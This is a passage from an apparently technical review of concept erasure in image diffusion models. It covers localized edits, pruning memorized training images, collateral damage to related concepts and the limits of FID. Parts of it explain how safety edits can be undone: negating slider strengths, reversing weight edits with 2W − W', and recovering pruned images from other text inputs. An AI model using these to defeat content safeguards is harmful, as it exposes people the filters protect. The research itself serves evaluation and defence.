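The profile makes a large difference on Stable Diffusion XL, but on Stable Diffusion 1.5 the strictest and most permissive profiles are only about five points apart, so most of the reduction there applies to everyone. When GPT-4.1-mini judged whether images respected a particular user's limits, 68% passed on Stable Diffusion XL, compared with 57% for the best alternative, SafetyDPO with rewritten prompts.

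These users are simulated, so the results don't show whether real people with the same attributes would want the same limits. A service that guessed a person's limits from their religion or mental health could easily apply a stereotype. Lei and colleagues recommend that users state their preferences explicitly, and one of their tests partly supports this. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 38% of images passed when the model received only personal attributes, 51% when it received only a list of banned and allowed categories, and 64% when it received both. The list was more useful than the attributes, but the gain from combining them would still give a company a reason to collect sensitive personal information.

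Some restrictions can't be left to users. Lei and colleagues want a minimum set that no user can switch off, covering material such as child sexual abuse images. Someone other than the user has to define that set, and the decision to put political content under a universal rule shows how easily it could extend to contested subjects. Parents also need to control their children's settings, which requires accounts and age checks outside the model.

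### When a safety control can work in reverse

A slider trained to reduce nudity may increase it when the user makes the strength negative. Sridhar and Vasconcelos use the same kind of slider to adjust attributes and to erase mature content. In *Concept Sliders*, making the strength negative generally reversed a slider's effect, but sliders for attributes without a clear opposite, such as wearing glasses, had a smaller negative range.

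Permanent weight edits have a similar weakness. Anyone with both the original matrix $W$ and the edited matrix $W'$ can apply the change backwards:

$$W_{\text{reversed}} = W - (W' - W) = 2W - W'$$

If an erasure moved a concept's output from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, the reversed matrix would give $(2,-1)$, which exaggerates the original output. Later layers may not turn this into a stronger version of the concept, and large changes can ruin the image. But the calculation takes seconds and needs no training data. Developers can avoid this particular problem by never releasing the unedited weights, but Stable Diffusion's are already public.

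The other methods in this section can also serve the opposite purpose. The UCE loop can strengthen a stereotype, and the layers that replace an offensive word with a harmless one can do the reverse. Some of PSA's training pairs even explicitly favour the unsafe image. But its most permissive profile produced fewer flagged images than the unedited model, so the training did not make the model more harmful for the profiles tested. Those profiles describe ordinary users, not an attacker who searches for the user vector that produces the worst images.

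A company that hosts its model can limit a slider to safe strengths and decide which user vectors to accept, but users of an open-weight model can ignore such limits. Withholding the sliders would not help much, since the method of Ezra and colleagues needs only the model and three prompts. The method can strengthen only what the model can still draw, so a developer who wants to stop users from strengthening a concept has to remove it from the model, which also prevents the medical teacher from using it.

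## Whether it matters where the edit is made

Researchers search for the right layers because they expect an edit there to work better and do less damage. This expectation combines three separate claims. A layer controls a concept if changing the layer changes whether the concept appears. It stores the concept if its weights hold the information needed to draw it. Editing the layer removes the concept if no prompt or other input can bring it back. The search methods described earlier mainly test control, while many safety claims depend on removal.

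### Training a few blocks or the whole model

The clearest evidence for localized edits in a diffusion transformer comes from Zarei and colleagues, who compared training selected blocks of PixArt-α with training all 28. They chose the blocks by attention contribution. To erase an artist's style, they trained five blocks with concept ablation's loss, using "a painting" as the substitute, and repeated this for each of the 30 artists the model imitates best. To teach the model a new subject, such as a particular dog, from a few photographs, they trained nine blocks. Because the model has not yet learned that dog, they located the general class "dog" instead.

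Compared with training the whole model, the results were:

| | Erasing a style | Teaching a new subject |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks trained | 5 of 28 | 9 of 28 |
| Main task | about equally successful | images matched the prompts better |
| Related concepts | better preserved | better preserved |
| FID on ordinary scenes | better | better |
| Training time | 15–20% shorter | shorter |
| Memory | about 30% lower | lower |

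Zarei and colleagues show the quality scores only as plots, so the exact size of these gains is hard to judge. The time saved is modest because each training step still runs the whole network, even when it updates only five blocks.

The comparison also lacks a control. Training fewer weights usually changes a model less, whichever weights they are, so five random blocks might have preserved related concepts just as well. Staniszewski and colleagues included such a control for written words, and their three located layers worked much better than other groups of three. Without the same test for artistic styles, the PixArt-α result supports training a small part of the model, but not necessarily the part that the search selected.

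The evidence for LocoEdit is weaker. Basu and colleagues state that editing only the located layers works better than editing every cross-attention layer, but they support this with a single figure of sample images and no scores. The figure covers objects and facts, not styles, and shows some prompts for which the all-layer edit gave the wrong result. Basu and colleagues also set LocoEdit's penalty to 0.01 for every model because that value gave the best edits, and an edit to all the layers might need a different one. UCE changes all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and still erases objects well, so editing every layer does not always fail.

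Basu and colleagues also compared LocoEdit with Diff-QuickFix, their earlier method, which edits the text encoder. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two methods removed artistic styles about equally well, while LocoEdit was better at updating facts and slightly worse at removing objects. To check for damage, they generated images from 320 ordinary prompts. The CLIP score was 30.04 before editing, and after a style edit it was 29.99 with LocoEdit and 29.61 with Diff-QuickFix. After an object edit, the scores were 29.40 and 29.32, respectively. Edits to different parts of the model had similar effects, so a successful edit in one place does not show that the concept is only there or that the edit had to be made there.

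### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

Language-model researchers have tested the link between location and editing more directly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether causal tracing predicts which layer is best to edit. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it already knew, such as the country in which a university is located. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure each layer's effect. They then used ROME, a closed-form edit, to write a false answer into one layer at a time, and scored each edit by

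$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the new answer. If an edit raises this probability from 0.20 to 0.92, it achieves 90% of the possible increase and scores 0.9.

Layers with a stronger tracing effect did not generally have higher rewrite scores, although they should if facts are easiest to change where tracing finds them. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%.

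Part of the explanation is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and when they measured how well an edit carried over to paraphrases and left similar subjects alone. They also tried erasing facts instead of replacing them. Across all the tasks and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

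They suggest that many layers could hold a given fact and that training happens to put it in some of them. Each layer adds to a running result, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This would explain why ROME can change a fact without editing the layers where tracing finds it.

These experiments covered short factual statements in two fairly small language models, so they don't settle the question for image generators. Diff-QuickFix is a partial counterexample, since tracing pointed to one layer in Stable Diffusion's text encoder and edits to later layers had no useful effect. LocoGen also avoids part of the problem, because it intervenes at the same key and value matrices that are later edited.

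In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that even a comparison with random locations can mislead. They tried to make Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, answer more truthfully. They used linear probes to select the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of these heads made the model more truthful, while the same procedure on 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like strong evidence that the selected heads had a special role in truthfulness.

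Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, and the difference disappeared. Random sets often worked as well as the selected one, and both worked nearly as well as training all the heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five worked as well as training all the heads, and none of the five had scored well with the probes. The original procedure had calculated its vectors from the same activity it used to choose the heads, so it worked better on the heads it chose.

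A fair test for an image editor should therefore compare the located layers with random sets of the same size and train each set as well as possible. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) uses part of this design on language models. It compares several ways of choosing parts of a model, including random choice, and gives the main groups the same number of parameters. It argues that unlearning is more robust when the parts are found by searching for the components that look up a fact and pass it to later layers than when they are found by tracing effects on the final answer. Hase and colleagues' result may therefore reflect a problem with causal tracing rather than with every form of localization.

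### Pruning neurons linked to memorized images

Image generators sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, especially if it appeared many times in the training data. This copying is a sharper test of localization than an artist's style, because researchers can compare the output with one known picture. Two groups concluded in 2024 that a small number of weights caused the copying and that setting them to zero stopped it.

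Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for individual neurons in the value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4's cross-attention layers. A memorized caption leads to the same picture whatever noise the model starts from, so even the first denoising step looks similar across different starting points. Their method, NeMo, uses this similarity as a quick measure of memorization:

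1. Find neurons that respond unusually strongly to the caption, and switch them off.
2. If the first steps still look too similar, lower the threshold and switch off more neurons.
3. Once the similarity is low enough, switch the neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then singly.
4. Keep off only those that the model needs to reproduce the image.

For images that the model copied almost exactly, NeMo found a median of four neurons per image, and just one in 28 cases. Switching off the selected neurons reduced the similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 0.80. General image quality hardly changed, even with 750 neurons switched off.

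Two of these neurons, both in the first value layer, accounted for 17% of the copied images. Hintersdorf and colleagues associated one with people and the other with podcast covers. When the model copied only part of an image, such as its layout, the median caption involved 21 neurons, and about a third involved 50 or more.

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, pruned a different part of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the second matrix in each feed-forward layer. They adapted Wanda, a method for making language models smaller, which scores each weight by

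$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert H_j\rVert_2$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $H_j$ lists the values of that input across a set of prompts. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 4 scores 2, more than a weight of 1 on an input of size 1. Chavhan and colleagues removed weights that were among the top 1% for memorized captions and also scored higher for those captions than for an empty prompt.

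Different groups of ten captions led to very similar sets of weights to prune. Pruning the weights found with one group also reduced copying for the rest of the 500 captions. The researchers concluded that memorized images share a small region of the model. They also fine-tuned the model on a dataset in which 100 images each appeared 50 times. An extraction test, which generates many pictures from each prompt and looks for near-identical ones, recovered eight of the 100 images before pruning and none afterward.

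### The images that remained

That test used ordinary prompts, so it could show only that prompts no longer produced the images. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, checked whether the pruned models could still reproduce them from other text vectors. They counted an image as reproducible if at least one of ten attempts gave a near-copy:

| | Stable Diffusion 1.4, original captions | Stable Diffusion 1.4, other inputs | Stable Diffusion 2.0, original captions | Stable Diffusion 2.0, other inputs |
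|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 98% | – | 100% | – |
| After NeMo | 20% | 99% | 6% | 100% |
| After Wanda | 0% | 72% | 0% | 53% |
| Images never memorized | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Pruning had mostly broken the connection between the caption and the image. The last row matters because, with enough effort, someone can find an input that makes the model produce almost any picture. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore limited the effort to a level too low to produce images the model had not memorized. Memorized images still reappeared easily under that limit.

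Stronger pruning did not solve the problem. Repeating NeMo to remove more neurons still left the images recoverable. Using Wanda to remove 10% of the weights instead of 1% eliminated them but seriously damaged the model's other images.

One of the paper's three further arguments that memorization is not local concerns the inputs. Kowalczuk and colleagues found 100 different text vectors that reproduced a single memorized image, and these were more spread out than random vectors. An edit that blocks the region around the original caption therefore leaves many other ways to produce the image.

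They also compared the model's internal activity for these 100 inputs. If one set of neurons stored the picture, the activity should be similar each time the model generates it. In the layers that NeMo prunes, the activity varied about as much as for 100 captions that produce different memorized images. In the layers that Wanda prunes, it varied slightly less.

The remaining argument is that the pruning methods select different weights for the same image when they start from different inputs. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured the overlap as the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. Wanda's overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others, largely because the measure counts layers where it selected nothing as perfect agreement. NeMo selected weights in only four of the seven layers it searched, while Wanda selected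 some in every layer.

Some of these arguments are stronger than others. Many inputs could lead to one picture even if its details were in a single layer. The activity comparison covers only the first denoising step. An overlap of 0.6 is also far from random, since two sets of 100 weights that share 75 would have that overlap. The stronger evidence is that the overlap was about as high between captions for different images. This fits Chavhan and colleagues' finding of a shared region, but suggests that the region responds to memorized captions in general and does not contain the individual pictures.

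Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of the weights covers only the layers that existing methods prune, so a memorized picture could still be concentrated elsewhere in the model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is also the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorized captions, so the researchers had to rely on a filtered subset of known prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Newer models generally train on data with fewer duplicates and memorize less, which leaves fewer images to test.

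### Repairing the whole model

Kowalczuk and colleagues' own solution trains all of the U-Net's weights. They collect many inputs that reproduce each memorized image and train the model to produce substitutes with similar content but different details. The substitutes come from a pruned model, so pruning is still useful as a step. They also train on ordinary captioned images to preserve the model's general abilities.

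After five passes through the data, Stable Diffusion 1.4 could still reproduce only 2% of the images, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 could reproduce 6%. For the older model, the 2% was a single picture with many duplicates in the training data. FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. The share was 3% after further fine-tuning on unrelated images, so the pictures did not readily return. The repair takes more computation than pruning because it requires generating new inputs and substitutes and then training the whole model.

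Other methods did worse in the same test. ESD left 98% of the images reproducible and concept ablation left 97%. SISS, which also fine-tunes the whole U-Net but was designed to remove individual training images, left 39%. Training every weight is therefore not enough, and the range of training inputs probably matters as much as the number of weights that change.

The repair changes the whole network and trains against many inputs per image, while pruning does neither. This makes it harder to treat the repair as evidence against localization. Kowalczuk and colleagues tried the same training with LoRA and found that it failed, which they take as a sign that the change has to be global. But LoRA restricts changes to a low rank, which could be why it failed. A better test would apply the full training to a few layers without that restriction and compare several choices of layers.

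### Control without removal

A small example shows how a layer can control an image without storing it. Suppose an early layer multiplies a text vector by the weights $w = (1, 0.5)$ to get a signal, and a later layer multiplies the signal by a fixed picture $m$:

$$\text{output} = (w \cdot c)\,m$$

The caption $c = (1,0)$ gives a signal of 1, so the model draws $m$. A pruning method finds that the first weight responds strongly to the caption and sets that weight to zero, leaving $w' = (0, 0.5)$. The caption now gives a signal of 0, so the model no longer draws $m$. But the input $(0,2)$ still gives a signal of 1, and the model again draws $m$ in full.

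Any test with the caption would confirm that the early layer controls the picture, but the picture is stored in the later layer. Setting both early weights to zero would stop any text input from reaching the picture, though in a real model other pictures would depend on the same weights. Even with those weights at zero, $m$ would remain in the file, so a user of an open-weight model could restore the connection.

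Hintersdorf and colleagues write that the neurons NeMo finds trigger the copying, while other parts of the U-Net, such as the convolutional layers, carry it out. But elsewhere they describe the same neurons as responsible for memorizing the images and recommend pruning as a permanent solution. The experiments support the first description, that the neurons trigger copying. LocoGen's results also concern control. Basu and colleagues call the layers it finds "controlling layers", although they describe the search as a way to locate knowledge.

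The claim about storage is the hardest of the three to test, because nobody knows in advance which weights of a trained model hold a given piece of knowledge. Using one localization method to check another shows only whether the two agree. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem in language models by choosing where the knowledge will be stored before training the model on it. Researchers can then check whether an unlearning method changes the right parameters. Zarei and colleagues list the lack of such a benchmark as a limitation of their own work and suggest building artificial datasets for which the storage locations are known.

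### Single images and broad concepts

The failure of pruning on memorized images does not prove that localized edits fail on concepts such as nudity or Van Gogh's style. Kowalczuk and colleagues stress that the two tasks have different aims. Removing a memorized photograph of a car should leave the model able to draw cars, including similar ones, whereas erasing the concept "car" should stop it from drawing any car.

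A memorized image is one fixed output that the model learned from repeated copies, often with the same caption. A style, by contrast, appears in many different pictures, and its name in many different prompts. The model is therefore more likely to process "Van Gogh" consistently, which could make the layers that control the style easier to find and edit.

In other respects, a broad concept is harder to remove than a near-copy of a photograph. The near-copy needs a lot of specific detail, so destroying that detail may be enough to prevent it. But a model can assemble many concepts from more general parts. If it can still draw a mask, a cape and pointed ears, it may be able to draw something very like Batman even after an edit has removed everything specific to him. The model may not store such a concept in a separate place that an edit could target.

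Tests do not always transfer between the two tasks either. UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack designed to recover erased concepts, failed to recover the images that NeMo and Wanda had hidden, although the images were still in the model. Separate tests are therefore needed to check whether an erased concept survives. In both tasks, though, an edit that stops a concept's name from working demonstrates control, but more evidence is needed to show that the concept has been removed.

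How much a concept's representation overlaps with others in the model may matter more than its location. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) keeps the data and the unlearning algorithms the same and varies only the model. With all three algorithms tested, models that represented pieces of knowledge more separately could forget the target with less damage to their other knowledge.

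## Damage to concepts that should have been kept

Erasing one concept usually makes a model worse at drawing others. The damage is greatest for concepts that resemble the erased one, but an edit can also make the model worse at combining several things in one picture or lower its overall image quality. Nearly all the detailed measurements of this damage come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5.

### Why erasing one concept changes others

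Concepts share directions inside the model, so, as with the closed-form edits, moving one also moves its neighbours. A single shared attribute can be enough. Take Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character. Suppose text vectors have three entries, for "yellow", "cartoon character" and "fruit", and the layer's matrix initially returns its input unchanged. Let Pikachu be $c = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and a banana $x = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. If TIME's closed-form edit maps Pikachu to an output of zero with almost no penalty, the new output for any vector $x$ is

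$$Wx = x - (c\cdot x)\,c$$

For the banana, $c \cdot x = 0.36$, so its output becomes about $(0.38, -0.29, 0.8)$. The output still represents a fruit, but its yellow component has shrunk by more than a third.

Real text vectors have no such labelled entries, but something similar happens in practice. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) erased Pikachu from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods, then prompted each edited model for other subjects. The table shows how many of ten images contained the requested subject. Receler trains a small add-on that suppresses the target.

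| Request | Unedited | UCE | Concept ablation | MACE | ESD | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Lemon | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Yellow bird | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Mickey Mouse | 9 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Bunny | 8 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

In a sample from the MACE model, the banana had the wrong colour, much as in the example. Moon and colleagues picked these words by hand, and with only ten images per request, a difference of one or two images means little. Their full test is more reliable. For each of 33 targets, they took the 100 dictionary words that CLIP rated closest to it and generated ten images of each. The unedited model drew the requested subject in 59% of images, compared with 54% after UCE, 32% after Receler and 26% after ESD.

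Fine-tuning also has this problem because it changes weights that many concepts share. The type of training data may affect which concepts are damaged. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that methods that learn the target from images can suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose.

### Similar objects, artists and pairs

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, introduced EraseBench, which uses over 100 concepts to test four kinds of relationship. For example, after erasing "cat" they ask for a tiger, which looks similar, and after erasing Van Gogh they ask for Cézanne. They also test members of the same category, such as a guppy after erasing "goldfish", and things often named together, such as the moon after erasing "sun".

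The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested concept in images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 after each of five methods was applied to it. Each concept had more than ten prompts, with ten images generated per prompt. AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder against prompts designed to bring the target concept back.

| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
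|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

UCE preserved other concepts best but left the erased object recognisable in more than 40% of the images. Artists were especially affected, and after Receler or AdvUnlearn erased one painter, CLIP recognised similar painters less than half as often. Recognition of other members of the erased concept's category also fell, from 92.1% to 36.7% after Receler and to 66.9% after MACE.

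CLIP can recognise a badly drawn tiger, so Amara and colleagues also used a model trained on human feedback to score images for visible defects, with higher scores meaning fewer defects. Images of concepts similar to "cat" scored 87.7 before the edit, 72.4 after UCE, 73.5 after MACE and 74.6 after AdvUnlearn. UCE therefore loses its advantage on this measure. Its tigers are still recognisable, but they have as many misshapen limbs and blurred patches as those of the other methods.

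Eleven people each compared 50 pairs of images showing concepts that the edit should have kept. Each pair had one image from the original model and one from an edited model. The participants generally preferred the original model's images for quality and found fewer distortions in them. All eleven worked at the researchers' own institution, but their judgements agree with the automatic scores.

Giving the erasure method a list of similar concepts to preserve can partly repair the damage. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added tigers and panthers to this list, images of those animals improved but did not fully recover. Adding unrelated items such as a house or a boat did not help. As the list of similar animals grew, the model began to generate cats again.

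The Pikachu example shows how this can happen in a linear layer. Suppose the editor preserves both "yellow", $(1,0,0)$, and "cartoon character", $(0,1,0)$. Pikachu's vector is a mixture of the two, so its output must be the same mixture of their outputs:

$$Wc = 0.6\,W\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix} + 0.8\,W\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix} = c$$

If both neighbouring concepts keep exactly their old outputs, Pikachu keeps its old output too, and the edit has no effect. Methods designed to preserve neighbouring concepts, such as CARE, have the same limit when those concepts share most of what identifies the target.

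Erasing a concept together with its synonyms helped a little more. When the method erased "cat", "kitten" and similar words together, the average defect score for similar objects was 78.3, compared with 71.9 when it erased only the main concept. Adding unrelated targets instead of synonyms gave 71.4. Using a substitute concept, such as "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh, did not reliably reduce the damage.

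### Attributes and categories

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when prompts add details to an object. Its benchmark, SEE (Side Effect Evaluation), combines 79 everyday objects with three sizes, three colours and three materials. A prompt may leave out any of these details, so each object has $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ versions, from "car" to "small red wooden car", for a total of 5,056 prompts. Saha and colleagues generated four images per prompt for each of six methods and checked them with CLIP and three models that answer questions about images.

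An edit that erases "car" should remove all 64 versions of it and keep everything else. CLIP detected the concepts to be kept in 92% of images from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, but in only 67% after UCE and 53–58% after the other five methods. The loss was greatest for concepts close to the target. Erasing "cup" cut recognition of wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47%, depending on the method, and models edited to erase "blue couch" could no longer draw a blue chair. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 were similar.

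The unedited model's 92% is surprisingly high. On GenEval, which tests how well images follow prompts, the same model gave a single object the right colour only 71% of the time. SEE's check is probably lenient about attributes, so its absolute scores are less informative than the drop after an edit.

SEE also measures attribute leakage, in which a detail meant for the erased object appears on another one. The prompt names two objects, such as "a wooden bench and a bird", after the edit has erased "bench". In the unedited model, CLIP found the attribute on the wrong object in 35% of images. This rose to 52% after UCE and 61% after SPM, with the other methods in between. The edit removes the bench but leaves "wooden" in the prompt, so the model may draw a wooden bird. In attention maps, the influence of "wooden" moved from where the bench had been to the bird.

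Erasing a whole category may cause the opposite problem, removing too little. When Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", the models still drew cars and bicycles on request. The researchers repeated this for 11 categories, asking for members of each with and without attributes. In seven categories, including animals, food and furniture, every method left the category recognisable in more than 80% of images. Kitchen items and indoor objects were the most affected, but were still recognisable in 57–66% of images.

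These methods evidently change the response to a word and to whatever lies near it in the model's representation, rather than to every member of a category. Those nearby concepts may include a wine glass but not a bicycle, so the same edit can remove too much and too little. Whether a surviving bicycle counts as a failure depends on the aim, but a developer who erases "weapon" would want rifles and knives to disappear too.

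The developer could instead erase every member and variant. Saha and colleagues found that this worked better one concept at a time. When they erased all 63 variants of "couch" together, the models still generated couches, but successive edits mostly removed them. They judged both approaches by how well each removed the target, but repeated edits can seriously damage other concepts. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, erased six artistic styles one after another. With UCE, average recognition of retained styles and objects fell from 81% to 29% after the second request.

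Some newer work tries to protect the link between an attribute and its object. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) takes techniques that repair this link in ordinary image generation and applies them to the concepts meant to be kept.

### Combining several things in one picture

An edit that removes nudity should not affect images generated from the prompt "a green banana and a brown dog". *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested such prompts on 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with an edit aimed at removing nudity. The edits were made with 16 methods, one of them used with two settings.

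They measured composition with T2I-CompBench++, which covers colour, shape, texture, number, several kinds of spatial relation and more complex scenes. To measure removal, they used 200 nudity prompts from I2P. They also had ChatGPT rewrite those prompts without the nudity, turning "a naked man" into "a man", and checked how well the images matched the new text. The table shows changes relative to the unedited model:

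| Method | Nudity removed | Composition | Rewritten prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0% | – | – | 17.9 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −84% | −93% | 73.1 |
| Scissorhands | 100% | −63% | −81% | 49.5 |
| SalUn | 100% | −48% | −74% | 23.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −37% | −65% | 18.5 |
| ResAlign, safer setting | 100% | −6% | −41% | 18.7 |
| ResAlign, gentler setting | 100% | −3% | −11% | 18.5 |
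| ACE | 99.5% | 0% | −15% | 18.3 |
| RECE | 97.5% | −5% | −12% | 17.8 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1% | −2% | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93% | −11% | −9% | 18.0 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −17% | −37% | 18.8 |
| SPM | 59% | 0% | −3% | 18.0 |

EraseDiff, which fine-tunes the model's weights broadly, removed all the nudity, but the edited model could hardly follow any prompt and often placed a generic figure in the middle of the picture. SalUn and Scissorhands produced repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls, and AdvUnlearn often left out the first object in the prompt. SPM did no measurable harm to composition, but it removed only 59% of the nudity.

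Removing a concept thoroughly does not always harm composition, although Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that there is a consistent trade-off between the two. In their own results, ACE, a method designed to keep a concept out of image edits as well as new images, removed 99.5% of the nudity with no loss in the average composition score. Six edited models removed all the nudity, with composition losses ranging from 3% to 84%, so thorough removal does not by itself determine the damage. The gentler setting of ResAlign, a method designed to make removal survive later fine-tuning, was one of the six and lost only 3%. MACE removed less nudity than UCE but did more harm, so weak removal doesn't guarantee preservation either.

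ACE's score for placing objects to the left, right, above or below one another fell by 31%, and gains in texture and shape hid this drop in the average. ACE also did 15% worse on the rewritten prompts. But Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already very poor at spatial relations, scoring 0.117 out of 1, so a small absolute change looks large as a percentage. On GenEval, the unedited model placed objects correctly 3.3% of the time, and ACE lowered this to 2.8%.

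GenEval results also suggest that editing damages a model's ability to draw two objects before its ability to draw one. Most edited models could still draw a single object. AdvUnlearn did so in 93% of images, the same as the unedited model, but its success with two objects fell from 35% to 20%, and ESD's fell to 24%. A test that used only single-object prompts would miss almost all of this damage.

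The measured damage depends on the test, however. AdvUnlearn lost 37% of its average composition score on T2I-CompBench++ but only 10% on GenEval. ACE and SPM scored close to or above the unedited model on both, which makes the good result for ACE more convincing.

The trade-off is easier to see within a single method. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained SalUn to remove nudity using different numbers of images. With 20 images, it removed 25% of the nudity on I2P, and with 1,000 it removed 97%. Over the same range, FID on ordinary scenes worsened from 17.9 to 23.7, and the images matched their captions less well. A stronger setting usually does more damage, but a better method can achieve the same removal with less.

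### Clothed people and harmless body parts

*Erasure or Erosion?* uses rewritten prompts to test the concepts closest to nudity, and most edits damaged these concepts more than composition in general. When the prompts described a person without the nudity, AdvUnlearn's score fell by 65%, while UCE's fell by only 2%.

Chen and colleagues looked at the body itself. They used NudeNet to count exposed body parts before and after each edit and calculated

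$$\text{GRD} = \text{EP}_{\text{sexual}} - \text{EP}_{\text{other}}$$

Here EP is the percentage by which the edit reduced the number of detected parts. The first group contains breasts, genitals and buttocks, and the second contains parts such as feet, armpits and bellies. A high value means the edit concentrated on the sexual parts.

The milder setting of Safe Latent Diffusion scored best, at 12 percentage points, followed by ESD-x and AdvUnlearn at about 10. SalUn scored −6, so it removed feet and bellies more thoroughly than genitals. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its training on unsafe images, which may teach the model to associate the whole body with nudity. A developer who looked only at the total number of exposed parts would count the missing feet as a success. However, the score measures only how selective an edit is, so a method that removes very little can still score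 well.

### What FID misses

AdvUnlearn and the gentler setting of ResAlign had almost identical FID scores, 18.48 and 18.49, both close to the unedited model's 17.87. Yet AdvUnlearn lost 37% of its composition score and ResAlign only 3%. The way FID works explains how it can miss such a large difference. FID compares only the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the image features in the real and generated sets:

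$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g\rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The FID formula does not use the captions. If a model drew a perfect dog for every banana prompt and a perfect banana for every dog prompt, its FID would not change. A model can therefore leave out objects or give them the wrong colours without worsening its FID, as long as its images as a whole still look like ordinary photographs.

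The formula also explains why FID hardly changes when an edit damages only a few concepts. If an edit ruins the images for ten captions out of 10,000, the average feature vector moves by a thousandth of the difference between the ruined images and the originals. The first term of the formula squares this distance, so it contributes only a millionth of the squared difference.

Other studies have also found that FID can improve while an edited model gets worse in other ways. When Moon and colleagues erased celebrities with MACE, FID improved slightly, from 13.20 to 12.98, but the share of images showing the requested neighbouring concept fell from 48% to 24%. Chen and colleagues erased nudity with ESD-u, first giving it one word and then four. The longer list improved FID from 19.3 to 15.3, the best score of any method in that test, but the images matched their captions less well and the edit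 removed less nudity.

FID can still detect a collapse, as it did with EraseDiff and Scissorhands. It is more sensitive when researchers calculate it separately for particular retained concepts, as Upman and colleagues do for CARE. Even then, it doesn't measure whether the model put the right object in the right place.

### How far the benchmarks agree

Chen and colleagues compared 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, counting some settings separately, such as the three strengths of Safe Latent Diffusion. Six also appear in *Erasure or Erosion?*. The table compares the results for nudity, with ranges where Chen and colleagues tried different word lists or numbers of training images. ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, rates how well images match ordinary captions, and higher scores are better. Chen and colleagues' ESD figures are for ESD-u.

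| Method | Removed, Komaei Koma and colleagues | Removed, Chen and colleagues | Composition | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 100% | 25–97% | −48% | −0.21 to 0.05 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 72–82% | −37% | −0.60 to −0.48 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 49–65% | +1% | 0.10 to 0.16 |
| ESD | 93% | 64–72% | −11% | −0.13 to 0.14 |
| MACE | 89.5% | 65% | −17% | −0.69 |
| SPM | 59% | 6–8% | 0% | 0.10 to 0.11 |

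In both studies, SPM removed the least and did little harm, AdvUnlearn removed a lot and did considerable damage, and UCE preserved the model well. Their results differ on how much damage SalUn did compared with AdvUnlearn and MACE, and the amounts removed also differ greatly. Komaei Koma and colleagues used only 200 nudity prompts, whereas Chen and colleagues used all of I2P and a different detector.

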